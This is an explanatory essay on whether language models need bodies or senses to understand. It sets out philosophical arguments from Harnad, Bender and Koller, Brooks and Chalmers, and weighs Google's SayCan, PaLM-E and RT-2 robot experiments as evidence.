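# SayCan, PaLM-E and RT-2 as replies to the embodiment objection against language models

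## What the embodiment objection says

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Given the start of a passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks one, appends it and repeats the step. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on LLMs. Researchers disagree about whether such a model understands the text it produces. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) surveyed the arguments on both sides in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* and called the debate heated.

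The embodiment objection is the claim that a system without senses or a body cannot mean, understand or be intelligent in the full sense. Critics used versions of it against earlier kinds of AI well before LLMs existed, and it seems to apply especially strongly to an LLM whose only contact with the world is text.

One reply is to give the model more than text. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so a user can show it a photograph and ask what is in it. Moving a robot requires a policy, a program, usually learned, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The policy reads the camera image, sends a command to the motors, and repeats this, often several times a second. It can lift a cup without having any word for it. A vision-language-action model does both jobs in one network. The philosopher David Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language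 Model be Conscious?*, observes that such extended models have elements of sensory and bodily grounding, the connection between a symbol and what it stands for. Google joined language models to cameras and robot arms in three systems, SayCan (2022), PaLM-E (2023) and RT-2 (2023), and defenders of LLMs cite them against the objection.

### The argument in two premises

The question behind the objection is much older than computers. In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, lines up Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume among those who tied thinking to the senses, with Plato and Descartes against them. He then puts the modern argument about language models into a short form, which runs roughly as follows:

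1. LLMs have no senses.
2. Nothing can really think without senses.
3. So LLMs do not really think.

As Chalmers states it, the second premise is that a being that thinks at a given time must have been able to sense at that time or earlier. The premise therefore allows that a person who loses every sense can go on thinking. He counts bodily senses, such as the feeling of where one's limbs are, as senses, and says that his analysis would work equally well for a version that also required movement.

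The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. Chalmers himself rejects the second, because he thinks a mind with no senses is possible. A robot is relevant only to the first. If a language model is connected to a camera and an arm, the combined system arguably has senses, in which case the argument no longer applies to it. But the robot doesn't affect the second premise or the conclusion about models that have only text, so a person who offers the robot as the whole answer has in effect conceded that conclusion.

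Even the first premise is harder to refute than it looks, because "sense" has several meanings. Chalmers distinguishes three: input from the outside world, sensory experience, and picture-like (analog) representation. A camera supplies input, but a text-only model already has input. The image reaches the model as digital data. It is an open question whether any experience accompanies it, so adding a camera may make no difference to a critic who uses "sense" to mean experience.

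The word "thought" is also broad. Chalmers notes that the critics he quotes share a core view but make various claims. Their texts contain at least four accounts of what an LLM lacks, concerning meaning, knowledge, skill and life. A robot can supply some of these more easily than others.

### The meaning claim

The problem of meaning is usually called the symbol grounding problem, a name the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave it. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of unknown characters using another, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. An adult might just manage it by drawing on a first language and experience of the world, as codebreakers have done with ancient languages. Someone with no first language could not. Harnad adds in a note that access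 to the entire body of Chinese literature would not help, which is close to an LLM's position.

In 1990 Harnad was criticizing a different sort of AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules and respond only to the symbols' shapes. He thought neural networks escaped the problem as long as nobody treated them as symbol systems, and he gave them a part in his solution. LLMs are neural networks, but they learn from text, whereas Harnad's networks were to learn from sensory input. Using a neural network therefore does not by itself solve the problem.

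He sketched a solution that works from the bottom up. Internal copies of what the senses receive allow a system to tell two horses apart. From many such copies, a network learns the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and the system can then attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. If "horse" and "stripes" are both tied to perception, "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes, and a person who knows this can recognise the first zebra they meet. Most words can therefore be grounded through a smaller set of basic ones.

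Thirty years later, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something outside language that a speaker uses *e* to convey. To understand *e* is to recover *i*. They argue that a language model can't learn this relation from its training text, however much text there is, because the text contains the expressions without the intents.

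They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, the octopus replies with a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!", and A may accept this because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks, and A begs to know how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus, which has never encountered sticks or bears, can't help her.

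As a prediction about text, this has not held up. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but a present-day chatbot gives sensible advice. They argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies because people always have new things to say. They underestimated how far a model can generalise beyond the sentences in its training data. Their claim that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects holds up better, since the octopus could give good advice about coconuts and still be unable to recognise one.

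This is also the part of the objection that a robot can address. Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning if its training adds grounding data to the text, such as photographs paired with words or a record of whether a conversation succeeded, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Photographs with no link to the text would not be enough. They also cite studies finding that children learn words best when child and adult are attending to the same thing.

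So a robot answers the meaning claim by finding the object someone names in surroundings where it could pick the wrong one. It should also handle new combinations of familiar words, such as Harnad's zebra, and act on what the speaker wants even when the speaker leaves part of it unsaid. Harnad's full standard is much higher. It requires a system that can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, on a human scale, and he grants that even this would not guarantee subjective meaning. He also rejects the idea of finishing a symbol system first and then plugging in cameras as peripherals, since picking out the right things in the world is most of the problem. The same complaint could be made about attaching a ready-made LLM to a robot.

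### The knowledge claim

In their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, think that a model trained only on text knows very little about things, even if its words have some tie to them. They treat language as one of several ways to compress information. Language handles separate objects, their properties and their relations well, but it is poor at irregular shapes, the motion of objects, or the small adjustments that keep a surfer on a wave. Pictures and recordings carry some of that information easily, and practised skill carries more. These methods have gaps too. For example, nobody can draw "either Picasso or Twombly". A person who has read a musical score still lacks something that a listener has, and the listener lacks something that the player has.

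Browning and LeCun concede more to LLMs than Bender and Koller do. They allow that the models have real understanding, because a model that regularly predicts the answers to puzzles must pick up some skill at puzzles. But they call this understanding shallow, like that of a student who has learned the jargon of a subject, and they hold that further training on text would never bring such a system close to human intelligence, even if it ran "until the heat death of the universe".

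Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that the systems could explain long division without being able to do it, and that they had a memory of roughly a paragraph. Neither is true of current models. But the argument rests on what people leave out when they write, and improving a model's arithmetic doesn't supply that missing information.

On this account, the fault lies in the training data. Browning and LeCun say that neural networks are very good at picking up the fine, context-dependent patterns that language misses, so a network trained on images and movements might acquire what a text-only model lacks. To answer the objection, a robot would have to show knowledge it could not have got from text, such as how hard to grip a paper cup or which way a stack of plates will fall. If the robot copes with a kitchen mainly because its language model was trained on so much text about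 kitchens, the experiment counts against Browning and LeCun in a different way, by showing that text contains more knowledge of the physical world than they supposed.

Knowing an object also involves knowing what one can do with it. *It takes a body to understand the world*, an article in The Conversation, gives the example of a paper sandwich wrapper. People know its look, feel and weight, so they see that they could scrunch it into a ball for a game or cover their hair with it. The psychologist James Gibson called such possibilities affordances. They depend on the body as much as on the object, since a creature without hands could not scrunch the wrapper.

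### The skill claim

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further and argued that AI should start from the body. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which states that to build an intelligent system, one must ground its representations in the physical world. The system has to draw all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals in physical action. Brooks reported that builders who accept this soon find little need for an internal symbolic description of the world, because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete in every detail, provided that the robot senses it appropriately and often enough.

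Brooks argues for this order of work mainly from the timetable of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and fish and other vertebrates only about 550 million years ago. By his dates, humans in roughly their present form appeared 2.5 million years ago, agriculture 19,000 years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He infers that moving and sensing in a changing environment were the hard part, and that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once those abilities are in place.

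Brooks considers an alternative reading, on which symbols were the key invention and researchers can skip the slow early stages. He answers that, in 1990, robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. LLMs later became able to write and handle expert knowledge while household robots still struggled, much as his ranking of difficulty would suggest. But engineers achieved this without first building the sensing and moving part, which his account of the order of development does not lead one to expect. A defender of Brooks can say that LLMs do not truly have these abilities, but that reply relies on one of the other claims.

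Herbert, a robot at MIT, shows what he had in mind. It wandered into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. No part of its program sent another part a message that it had found a can. The can finder steered the robot until the arm was in line with the can. The arm began to move when its own program detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Herbert could therefore take a can that a person handed to it, without any plan for that event.

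Brooks judged a system by whether it did simple tasks robustly in noisy, complex environments, whereas traditional AI did sophisticated reasoning in impoverished ones. He had little patience with critics who tested a system on obscure puzzles. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) restated the aim as building complete robots that are situated and embodied. He has not changed his mind, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a recent post in which Brooks republished his 2011 paper arguing for embodied intelligence.

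A robot that runs on a language model can meet the practical part of Brooks's standard by working reliably in rooms that nobody has arranged for it, among people who move things and get in the way. It cannot meet the part about order, because its language came first and its body later. If such a robot became as dependable as an animal, it would have done so without following Brooks's recommendation, which would be evidence that he was wrong about the order.

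### The life claim

Enactivists hold that thinking is part of how a living creature keeps itself going in its surroundings. For them, the difference that counts between Brooks's elephant and his robots is that the elephant is alive. Anthony Chemero, a professor of philosophy and psychology, set out a version of this view in a co-authored paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023) summarises the paper and quotes him. Chemero accepts that computers are intelligent in the everyday sense but denies that LLMs are intelligent in the way humans are. He says LLMs "don't give a damn." In his view, they do not know what their sentences mean or care whether the sentences are true, so he would rather call their inventions "bullshitting" than "hallucinating".

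Chemero says that people care about their own survival and about the world they live in because they are living beings, always surrounded by other people and by a material and cultural environment. A robot arm is in a material environment too, but it loses nothing when it drops a cup, and if it breaks, a technician replaces the part. It has a body in the sense that matters to Brooks but lacks the concern that Chemero thinks comes with a human body.

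To answer Chemero, a robot would need to have something at stake, and it is hard to say what would show that it did. A designer can easily program a machine to avoid damage or look for power. Brooks's group planned a six-legged robot, Attila, that would walk for about half an hour and then recharge from solar cells for about four and a half hours, but few people would conclude that sunlight mattered to Attila. Chemero's quoted remarks contain no test, and a higher score at picking up objects is plainly not one. Most of what roboticists could do would therefore not count against the life claim, which also makes the claim less useful for predicting what machines will be able to do.

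Enactivists have their own difficulty with LLMs. According to the preprint *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, theories of embodied and enactive cognition had long held that the linguistic competence LLMs now show was impossible without "sense-making", the meaningful perspective of a living being. Defenders of these theories must now accept either that LLMs make sense of things without a biological body, or that this competence never required sense-making. The second option keeps the link between life and meaning, but it means fluent language can no longer be treated as a sign of either. Enactivists would face the same choice about skilled action if a robot moved as fluently as LLMs write.

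## How the three systems work, and the reply built on them

The three systems differ in how much of the perception and movement the language model handles. SayCan's language model receives only text, and separate programs process the camera images and control the robot. PaLM-E adds images to the language model's input. In RT-2, a single network takes the instruction and the camera image and outputs the arm's movements.

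### SayCan

A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot without one. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) instead had the model choose from a fixed list of 551 skills, each a short behaviour with a text label such as "pick up the sponge", and trained policies to carry them out.

The language model is PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The program gives PaLM the user's request followed by "I would: 1." and computes how probable each label on the list is as the next few words, rather than letting PaLM write a plan freely. That probability serves as a score for how useful the skill would be, and it depends on text alone.

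The other half of the rule comes from a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. The team trained it by trial and error, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it failed, so its estimate amounts to the probability that the skill will succeed from where the robot now stands. This is SayCan's version of an affordance. With an apple in front of the camera, "pick up the apple" gets a high value, and in an empty corridor no picking skill does. For each skill the program computes

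*p*(label | instruction and steps so far) × *p*(success | current state, label)

and the robot performs the skill with the largest product. Multiplying makes sense if a skill that fails brings the task no closer to completion.

Suppose a user asks for help with a spill and no sponge is in view. In this invented example, the LLM gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The value function puts the chance of picking up the absent sponge at 0.1 and the chance of finding one at 0.9. The products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot goes to look for a sponge. The program then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores the whole list again. Now that the sponge is in front of the camera, the estimate for picking it up rises, and that skill gets the highest score. The loop ends when "done" scores highest.

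Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions on a mobile one-armed robot, in a real office kitchen and in a mock kitchen where it had learned its skills. Human raters judged whether the chosen steps were right and, separately, whether the robot completed the task. In the mock kitchen, the system planned 84% of the instructions correctly and executed 74%. In the real one, it planned 81% correctly and executed 60%, so changing kitchens reduced execution much more than planning. When the team added skills for handling drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them. Ahn and colleagues say the main bottleneck is the range and reliability of the skills, and that the system cannot easily recover when a skill fails despite a high estimated chance of success.

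With the value function, the system planned 84% of the instructions correctly, against 67% without it. This is a smaller effect than the introduction to the SayCan paper claims when it states that grounding "nearly doubles" performance. A variant in which the LLM wrote its own steps and the program matched each one to the most similar skill reached 74%. The value function mattered most for eleven instructions that tested whether the robot took account of its current situation. "Put the coke on the counter", for example, calls for different steps depending on whether the robot is already holding the can. The success rate on these rose from 18% (two instructions) to 64% (seven). One would expect this result if perception was improving the plans, but the sample is tiny.

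The language model mattered more. When the team removed it and fed the instructions straight to the robot's policy, the robot completed none of them. Matching each instruction to the nearest command the policy knew raised the success rate only to 9%. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, a smaller language model, cut the success rate from 84% to 70% for planning and from 74% to 61% for execution. A model trained only on text was therefore giving the robot knowledge it needed, such as that a person who has just exercised would prefer water and an apple to soda and chips. The language model also caused 65% of the system's errors, and the system had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Having the language model write a short explanation before it scored the skills helped with negation.

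SayCan has an obvious weakness as a reply to the meaning claim, because PaLM never receives an image of a sponge. The policies and the value function connect the label to the object, while PaLM predicts text just as it did before it was attached to a robot. Ahn and colleagues leave the question of how the robot's experience could improve the language model to future work. They use "grounding" mostly in the roboticist's sense of fitting a plan to the actual scene. The combined system may be grounded in Harnad's sense, but the LLM inside it is not.

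### PaLM-E

*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model the image itself. This was possible because an LLM first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all later computation on the vectors. PaLM has one vector for each of its roughly 256,000 possible tokens, but the later computation doesn't require a vector to have come from a word.

PaLM-E therefore adds an encoder, a network that turns an image into several vectors of the same length as the word vectors. For a question such as "What is in [image]?", the model receives one sequence: the vectors for "What", "is" and "in", then the image's vectors, then the vector for "?". Training adjusts the encoder until the language model's output is right. The largest version joins the 540-billion-parameter PaLM to a 22-billion-parameter image network.

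PaLM-E still outputs text. If the user asks how to grasp a green block with an orange one on top, it might answer that the robot should first put the orange block on the table. Separate policies turn each step into movement, as in SayCan. In one setup, PaLM-E issues a written subgoal about once a second, and the policy following it commands the arm five times a second. A new image arrives after each step, so the model can change its plan if something goes wrong or a person moves a block. PaLM-E has to learn which skills the robot has, because no value function filters its suggestions.

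The clearest results come from a simulated robot that had to grasp and stack blocks, with only 320 training examples for each of the two tasks. PaLM-E's planning success rates were 31% and 33% when Driess and colleagues trained it on this robot's data alone, and 74% and 75% when they trained it on what they call the full mixture. Transfer, meaning better performance on one kind of task as a result of training on another, more than doubled the success rate. SayCan reached 39% and 33%, even though the experimenters gave it perfect affordances, meaning information about which actions were currently possible. That information isn't enough for a language model to choose which block to move first if it can't see how the blocks are stacked.

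About nine-tenths of the full mixture was images and text from the internet, but it also included data from two other robots, and the experiment does not separate how much each source contributed to this gain. The gain also depended on data being scarce. With the complete training set of 96,000 scenes, the single-robot model reached 96% and 93%, and the mixture added only a point or two. With 320 examples, an encoder designed to split a scene into separate objects did even better than the mixture (83% and 76%) without a large web dataset. For this task, then, extra data, mostly from the web, or a better way of representing space could help make up for missing robot data.

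A comparison in the appendix better isolates the contribution of text. Driess and colleagues described each block to the model by numbers such as its position and size, instead of showing it an image. They trained on scenes with three to five blocks and tested on scenes with eight. The model planned 91% of the grasping tasks and 89% of the stacking tasks correctly when it used PaLM's text-trained network, but only 25% and 7% when it used the same kind of network without text training. The two versions had done equally well on scenes with three to five blocks. Browning and LeCun would have to explain why training on text should help so much with piles of blocks. They could answer that the advantage may come from a general ability to handle longer lists, and not from any knowledge of blocks.

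The evidence from real robots is more limited. PaLM-E guided an arm that pushed blocks around a table, and it coped with a toy turtle that was not in the robot data. Driess and colleagues report that it carried out long tasks in a real kitchen even when people interfered, but they give no success rate.

### RT-2

PaLM-E's separate policies benefit from the language model's knowledge only through the short instructions they receive. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed this division by treating movements as another kind of text. They built RT-2, a vision-language-action model, by further training two existing vision-language models, PaLM-E and another Google model called PaLI-X.

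Each movement is a string of eight integers. One indicates whether to end the task, three give the change in the hand's position, three give the change in its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. All but the stop signal are continuous quantities, so Brohan and colleagues divide the range of each into 256 equal bins and use the bin number. A complete movement looks like "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000. For PaLM-E, the team reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in its vocabulary to represent the bin numbers.

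During training, the model receives a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to pick up the can, and learns to predict the integers that match what a human demonstrator did. The demonstrations came from 13 robots that spent 17 months in an office kitchen. In operation, the program converts the predicted integers into a movement, takes a new image and queries the model again. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, runs on remote servers and repeats this cycle one to three times a second.

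Brohan and colleagues also kept the original web data in the training mix, a method they call co-fine-tuning, so that the model would retain what it had learned from that data. Robot data made up about half of the mix for the PaLI-X version.

The RT-2 team ran about 6,000 trials, comparing RT-2 mainly with RT-1, an earlier and far smaller policy that learned from the same demonstrations but did not start from a vision-language model. On familiar tasks, the systems did equally well, with success rates a little over 90%. With new objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions of RT-2 averaged 62%, while RT-1 averaged 32%. The web training didn't improve performance on familiar tasks, but it helped the robot do the same things with new objects and in new places.

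A further test used instructions that the demonstrations alone could not have taught the robot to follow. The robot had to push a can onto a picture of a heart, move a banana near "the sum of two plus one", take a can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, and put an apple in a green cup when the request came in Spanish. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1. Its results varied widely by task, with 82% on symbols, 53% on recognising people and 25% on arithmetic. The version built on PaLM-E did better on arithmetic, at 35%, but succeeded 40% of the time overall.

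RT-2 is also much larger than RT-1, so size might explain the difference. To check, Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version in several ways and tested each under new conditions:

| Training of the 5-billion-parameter model | Average success in new conditions |
|---|---|
| From scratch, with no web training | 9% |
| Web training first, then robot data only | 42% |
| Web training first, then robot and web data together | 44% |

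Size did not help without web training. Nearly all of the improvement came from starting with a network already trained on web data, and keeping web data in the later training added only two points (eleven in the largest model). But a network can learn more from robot data than the 9% suggests. RT-1, a small network suited to the amount of data available, scored 32% after training on the same demonstrations. The step from 32% to 44% is therefore the fairer estimate of what web training added at this size.

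RT-2 acquired no new motions from the web. Brohan and colleagues say its physical skills stayed within the range of the demonstrations, though it learned to use them in new ways. It could carry a can to a celebrity's photograph because it had already learned to carry cans. It did badly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding towels. In a separate tabletop test, it moved to the right object but failed to control it. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana swung away because the arm pushed it far from its centre of mass. This is close to what Browning and LeCun's account would predict. RT-2 learned from the web about things that people name and photograph, but it lacked a feel for weight and contact, which people seldom write down.

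### The reply at its strongest

Chalmers uses "LLM+" to mean a language model with added capacities, such as vision or control of a body. In a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in November 2022, he discussed six things that critics think LLMs lack and that consciousness might require, including senses and embodiment. His most direct answer to the objection about senses and embodiment was that LLM+ systems avoid it because they have "plenty of grounding", and he showed SayCan as an example of a model grounded in the control of a body.

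Chalmers makes the same reply in the version he published in the *Boston Review* in August 2023, but in its passage on embodiment he mentions no robot and claims only "elements" of grounding. This weaker wording suits SayCan better, since its language model has no senses of its own. RT-2, which had appeared by then, would have been a stronger example. In both versions he calls the objection temporary because, even if thought or consciousness requires senses and a body, engineers can give them to future models.

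The engineers' papers take a similar position. Ahn and colleagues accept that LLMs are ungrounded, citing Bender and Koller, and propose a remedy in which the robot serves as the model's "hands and eyes". Driess and colleagues go further and present PaLM-E as a way to "establish the link between words and percepts", which is close to what Harnad asked for. On this view, the critics are right about text-only models, and adding a robot is meant to fix the problem they identified, so the reply targets the first premise of the two-premise argument.

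The experiments on transfer strengthen the reply, because they make it harder to maintain that the language model and the robot are just two machines joined together. In RT-2 the same parameters process the word "heart", the picture of a heart and the movement towards it. The robot's demonstrations didn't teach it to carry cans to hearts, so it must have drawn on what the network learned about hearts from the web. RT-2 can pick a named thing out of several, which Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't do, and it can do so for many things that no one showed the robot. It can also sometimes act on what a speaker leaves unsaid. After some extra training to write a short plan before moving, it could work out that an energy drink would suit someone who was tired.

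A defender can add that this knowledge was easy to connect to perception and action. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, his slides for an address to the American Philosophical Association, Chalmers (2023) accepts that LLMs lack skills and know-how but thinks that developers can "easily" extend them to embodied models that have both. He points to how little extra training text models had needed for recognition and action, and suggests, with a question mark, that their text already contains much of the background for skilled action. RT-2's later results bear out his suggestion about background. His "easily" is harder to accept, because the robot still needed 17 months of demonstrations and could only recombine the motions in them.

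These experiments also show mainly that text and images help robots act. They give little evidence that having a body makes a language model better at thinking. In a debate at New York University, Chalmers (2023, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*) said that before LLMs he would have expected models with senses to outperform text-only ones even on reasoning tests. By March 2023 he found this "not so clear", because adding images and other inputs sometimes gave a small boost on such tests and sometimes none.

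## Critics' counter-replies, and the view that no body is needed

The experiments above show how a language model can help a robot, but the embodiment objection is about whether a language model needs a body to understand language. Critics made this point in several ways. Some philosophers more sympathetic to language models concluded instead that the models never needed robot bodies to understand language.

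### Language learned outside a shared world

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes a language model from the system built around it. The bare model only predicts likely sequences of words, so in his view it cannot believe that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, any more than an encyclopedia can. A whole system might have beliefs, but only if it can check its words against the world and revise them. People routinely do this by looking, asking someone who knows, and settling disagreements by consulting the world they share.

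A robot is an obvious way to build such a system, and Shanahan takes SayCan as his example. He allows that its words are arguably grounded, because a phrase such as "find a sponge" connects what the camera detects to what the robot does. But PaLM learned those words by predicting text, not by talking with people during shared activities. The robot also uses very little language, since it only takes instructions and names its next step. If it said "I can get you a cup" and fetched one, a user might say it knew a cup was there, but Shanahan thinks a wise engineer would hesitate to say it really understood the situation.

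The complaint that the robot uses little language is weaker against PaLM-E, which also captions photographs and answers questions about them. PaLM-E can also do some of the checking that Shanahan asks for. Driess and colleagues showed it images from a kitchen robot and asked whether a skill had succeeded. The best versions scored 0.91, where 1 is perfect, while PaLI, a vision-language model without robot training, scored 0.73. When asked whether a skill was possible in the scene, PaLM-E scored up to 0.91, compared with 0.63 for value functions like SayCan's.

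PaLM-E can detect a failed step and plan again, but this is still less than Shanahan wants, because its parameters stay fixed and it learns nothing lasting from the failure. He imagines a vision-language model that tests its guesses about an image and retrains itself to avoid the false ones, and says that talk of belief would perhaps be less problematic for such a model. Neither PaLM-E nor RT-2 works this way. He also worries that a model may output "dog" because it has detected a kennel, since the two often appear in the same pictures. RT-2 faces a stricter test than a captioning model, because a robot arm visibly fails when it reaches for the wrong object. RT-2's results with new objects suggest that it connects many words to the right things.

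Shanahan's point about how the model learned language applies to all three systems, since PaLM-E and RT-2 also start from networks that learned most of their language by prediction. The nearest thing to joint activity in PaLM-E's training is a set of recordings in which a person typed a short command every four seconds while a robot pushed blocks around a table. It's less clear how much this history matters. In his discussion of fine-tuning, Shanahan writes that the final product matters more than "the process by which it is produced", though he adds that the process is important too. By that standard, a critic should be able to name something the robot cannot do because of how it learned language.

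### Six verbs and a score of zero

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more practical criticism in August 2022. He warned that a robot that misunderstands people could do harm, and pointed out that SayCan handled six verbs, while an average person understands thousands. He wrote that it succeeded about 75% of the time at best, scored 0% on some actions, and would probably do worse with more actions to choose from. He blamed the language model, which he regards as a superficial statistical mimic with no rich model of the world.

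His figures are mostly fair. Ahn and colleagues also count six verbs, and 75% is close to the average in the easier of the two kitchens. But the robot's best result there was 100%, on the 15 requests for a single skill, and it carried out 47% of the long requests. The evidence on the effect of more options is mixed. The system planned every request correctly when the wording of the action varied, but only 67% when the wording of the object or place did ("bring me a fruit"). Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of objects and places. But adding the drawer skills did not make the system worse at its other tasks.

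The 0% figure is also real, but it does not support Marcus's diagnosis. It comes from an appendix with three drawer tasks:

| Instruction | Correct plans | Successful executions |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the 7up in the drawer | 100% | 83% |
| Restock the coke into the drawer | 100% | 17% |
| Restock the coke and pepsi into the drawer | 100% | 0% |

The robot failed mainly because it did not open the drawer wide enough or close it completely. This supports Browning and LeCun, since text was enough for the plan but not for the skill of pulling a drawer. A better example for Marcus is a French request for help with a spilled Coke. The system failed to plan a response, although it succeeded with the same request in English, Chinese and Spanish.

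Marcus is right that a home robot needs to be far more reliable than SayCan. He asks the reader to imagine a robot that succeeds three times out of four at lifting a grandfather into bed. SayCan was therefore a weak answer to the skill claim. Answering the meaning claim requires less reliability, because a child who keeps dropping cups can still know what "cup" means.

### Whether robot experience improved the language model

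If understanding requires a body, one might expect a language model to understand more after training with one. But the gains in the three systems went mostly from text and web images to the robot. In SayCan, the robot's experience could not improve PaLM, because PaLM's parameters never changed, and Ahn and colleagues left open whether such experience would improve a language model.

PaLM-E offers some evidence that seems at first to count against embodiment. Driess and colleagues ran 21 text-only tests on three sizes of PaLM and on the versions of PaLM-E built from them. The table shows the average scores before and after the additional training.

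| PaLM-E version | Generating language | Understanding language |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 32.4 → 4.1 | 64.7 → 55.0 |
| 84 billion parameters | 47.8 → 18.4 | 72.3 → 69.2 |
| 562 billion parameters | 53.8 → 51.7 | 78.2 → 78.5 |

The smallest model lost 87.3% of its score for generating language, and the largest lost 3.9%. The smallest model's score fell from 57.8 to 1.4 on one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

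PaLM-E's loss of language ability does not show that having a body harms language or does nothing for it. Training a network on new material changes the same parameters that store what it learned before, so it can lose abilities that the new material does not exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Only 0.5% of PaLM-E's training mixture was plain text, and only 8.9% was robot data. The loss could therefore have come from the web images, and a model trained on the same mixture without the robot data might have forgotten just as much. Driess and colleagues also trained versions with the language model frozen, adjusting only the network that feeds it images. These versions kept all of PaLM's language ability but could not gain any.

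The tests were also poorly suited to detecting a benefit. Several cover trivia, which robot data would not teach. The most relevant is PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, on which the largest model rose from 83.9 to 84.9. It improved by similar amounts on tests that have little to do with physics, so the PIQA gain is almost no evidence about the effect of the robot data. A proper experiment would train two models on the same text and images, add robot data to one and an equal amount of other data to the other, and then test both on questions about physical situations.

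Chalmers gives a reason to expect only a modest benefit even then. Suppose engineers spelled out all of a multimodal model's image data as text and trained a text-only model on it. If both models were powerful enough, he argues, they should answer text questions about equally well, because they have the same information. A body would then help a model answer such questions only by supplying facts that its text leaves out. Browning and LeCun say text leaves out many facts, but PaLM-E's robot data mostly paired scenes with written plans and answers, so it could hardly have taught the model how heavy a block feels.

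### Borrowed grounding and living bodies

In a footnote, Shanahan says that an LLM's symbols have grounding in Harnad's sense only "indirectly and parasitically", through the people who wrote its training text. A text-only model gets all its grounding this way because it has no initial set of words tied to perception, such as the "horse" and "stripes" from which Harnad builds "zebra". RT-2 has a modest set, since it can find a can or a banana with its own camera, and captioned photographs extend that set to many other things. Harnad could still object that RT-2 learned names before it tied them to perception, and that it can act on very few of its words, though better robots could meet both objections.

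Better robots would not help with the enactivists' objection. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI, describes Tom Ziemke's distinction between several forms of embodiment, ranging from structural coupling, in which a system and its surroundings affect each other, to the organismic embodiment of a living body. Robot experiments measure coupling, and a robot's success rate would be the same whether or not it was alive. To answer the enactivists, one would have to either argue that thought does not require life or build something living.

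Some theories in this tradition demand less. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) considers what would follow for machines if the mind is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended, as the "4E" view holds. The way to build conscious AI would then be through robotics, combined with developmental learning and social interaction. A conscious drone would experience the world differently from a conscious humanoid, because its movements would change what it senses in different ways. The three Google systems have robot bodies, but they learned from stored data rather than by growing up among people.

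Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed a still more modest standard in 2023, in a list of indicators of consciousness that *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reproduces. Two of the indicators are agency and embodiment. A system shows agency if it learns from feedback and selects outputs to pursue goals, especially if it responds flexibly when goals compete. It shows embodiment if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. Having a robot arm is therefore not enough, because the system must also learn, for example, how its own movements change the camera image.

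According to *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Butlin and colleagues concluded that no current AI system satisfied their criteria. PaLM-E would be a doubtful case on both indicators. It pursues a goal and replans when a step fails, but it learned to do so from recorded examples rather than from the results of its own actions. It can predict whether a skill will work, which is a partial model of what its outputs do, but its training never required it to predict how the scene would look afterwards. SayCan's value functions learned from success and failure, but they are not part of the language model. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* argues that we should be agnostic about whether even a system with every indicator was conscious.

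### Thinking without senses

The participants in all these exchanges assume that a language model must compensate for having no body. Chalmers denies this. He defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no sensory imagery. If such a being is possible, thought does not require senses, and the second premise of the argument against LLMs is false.

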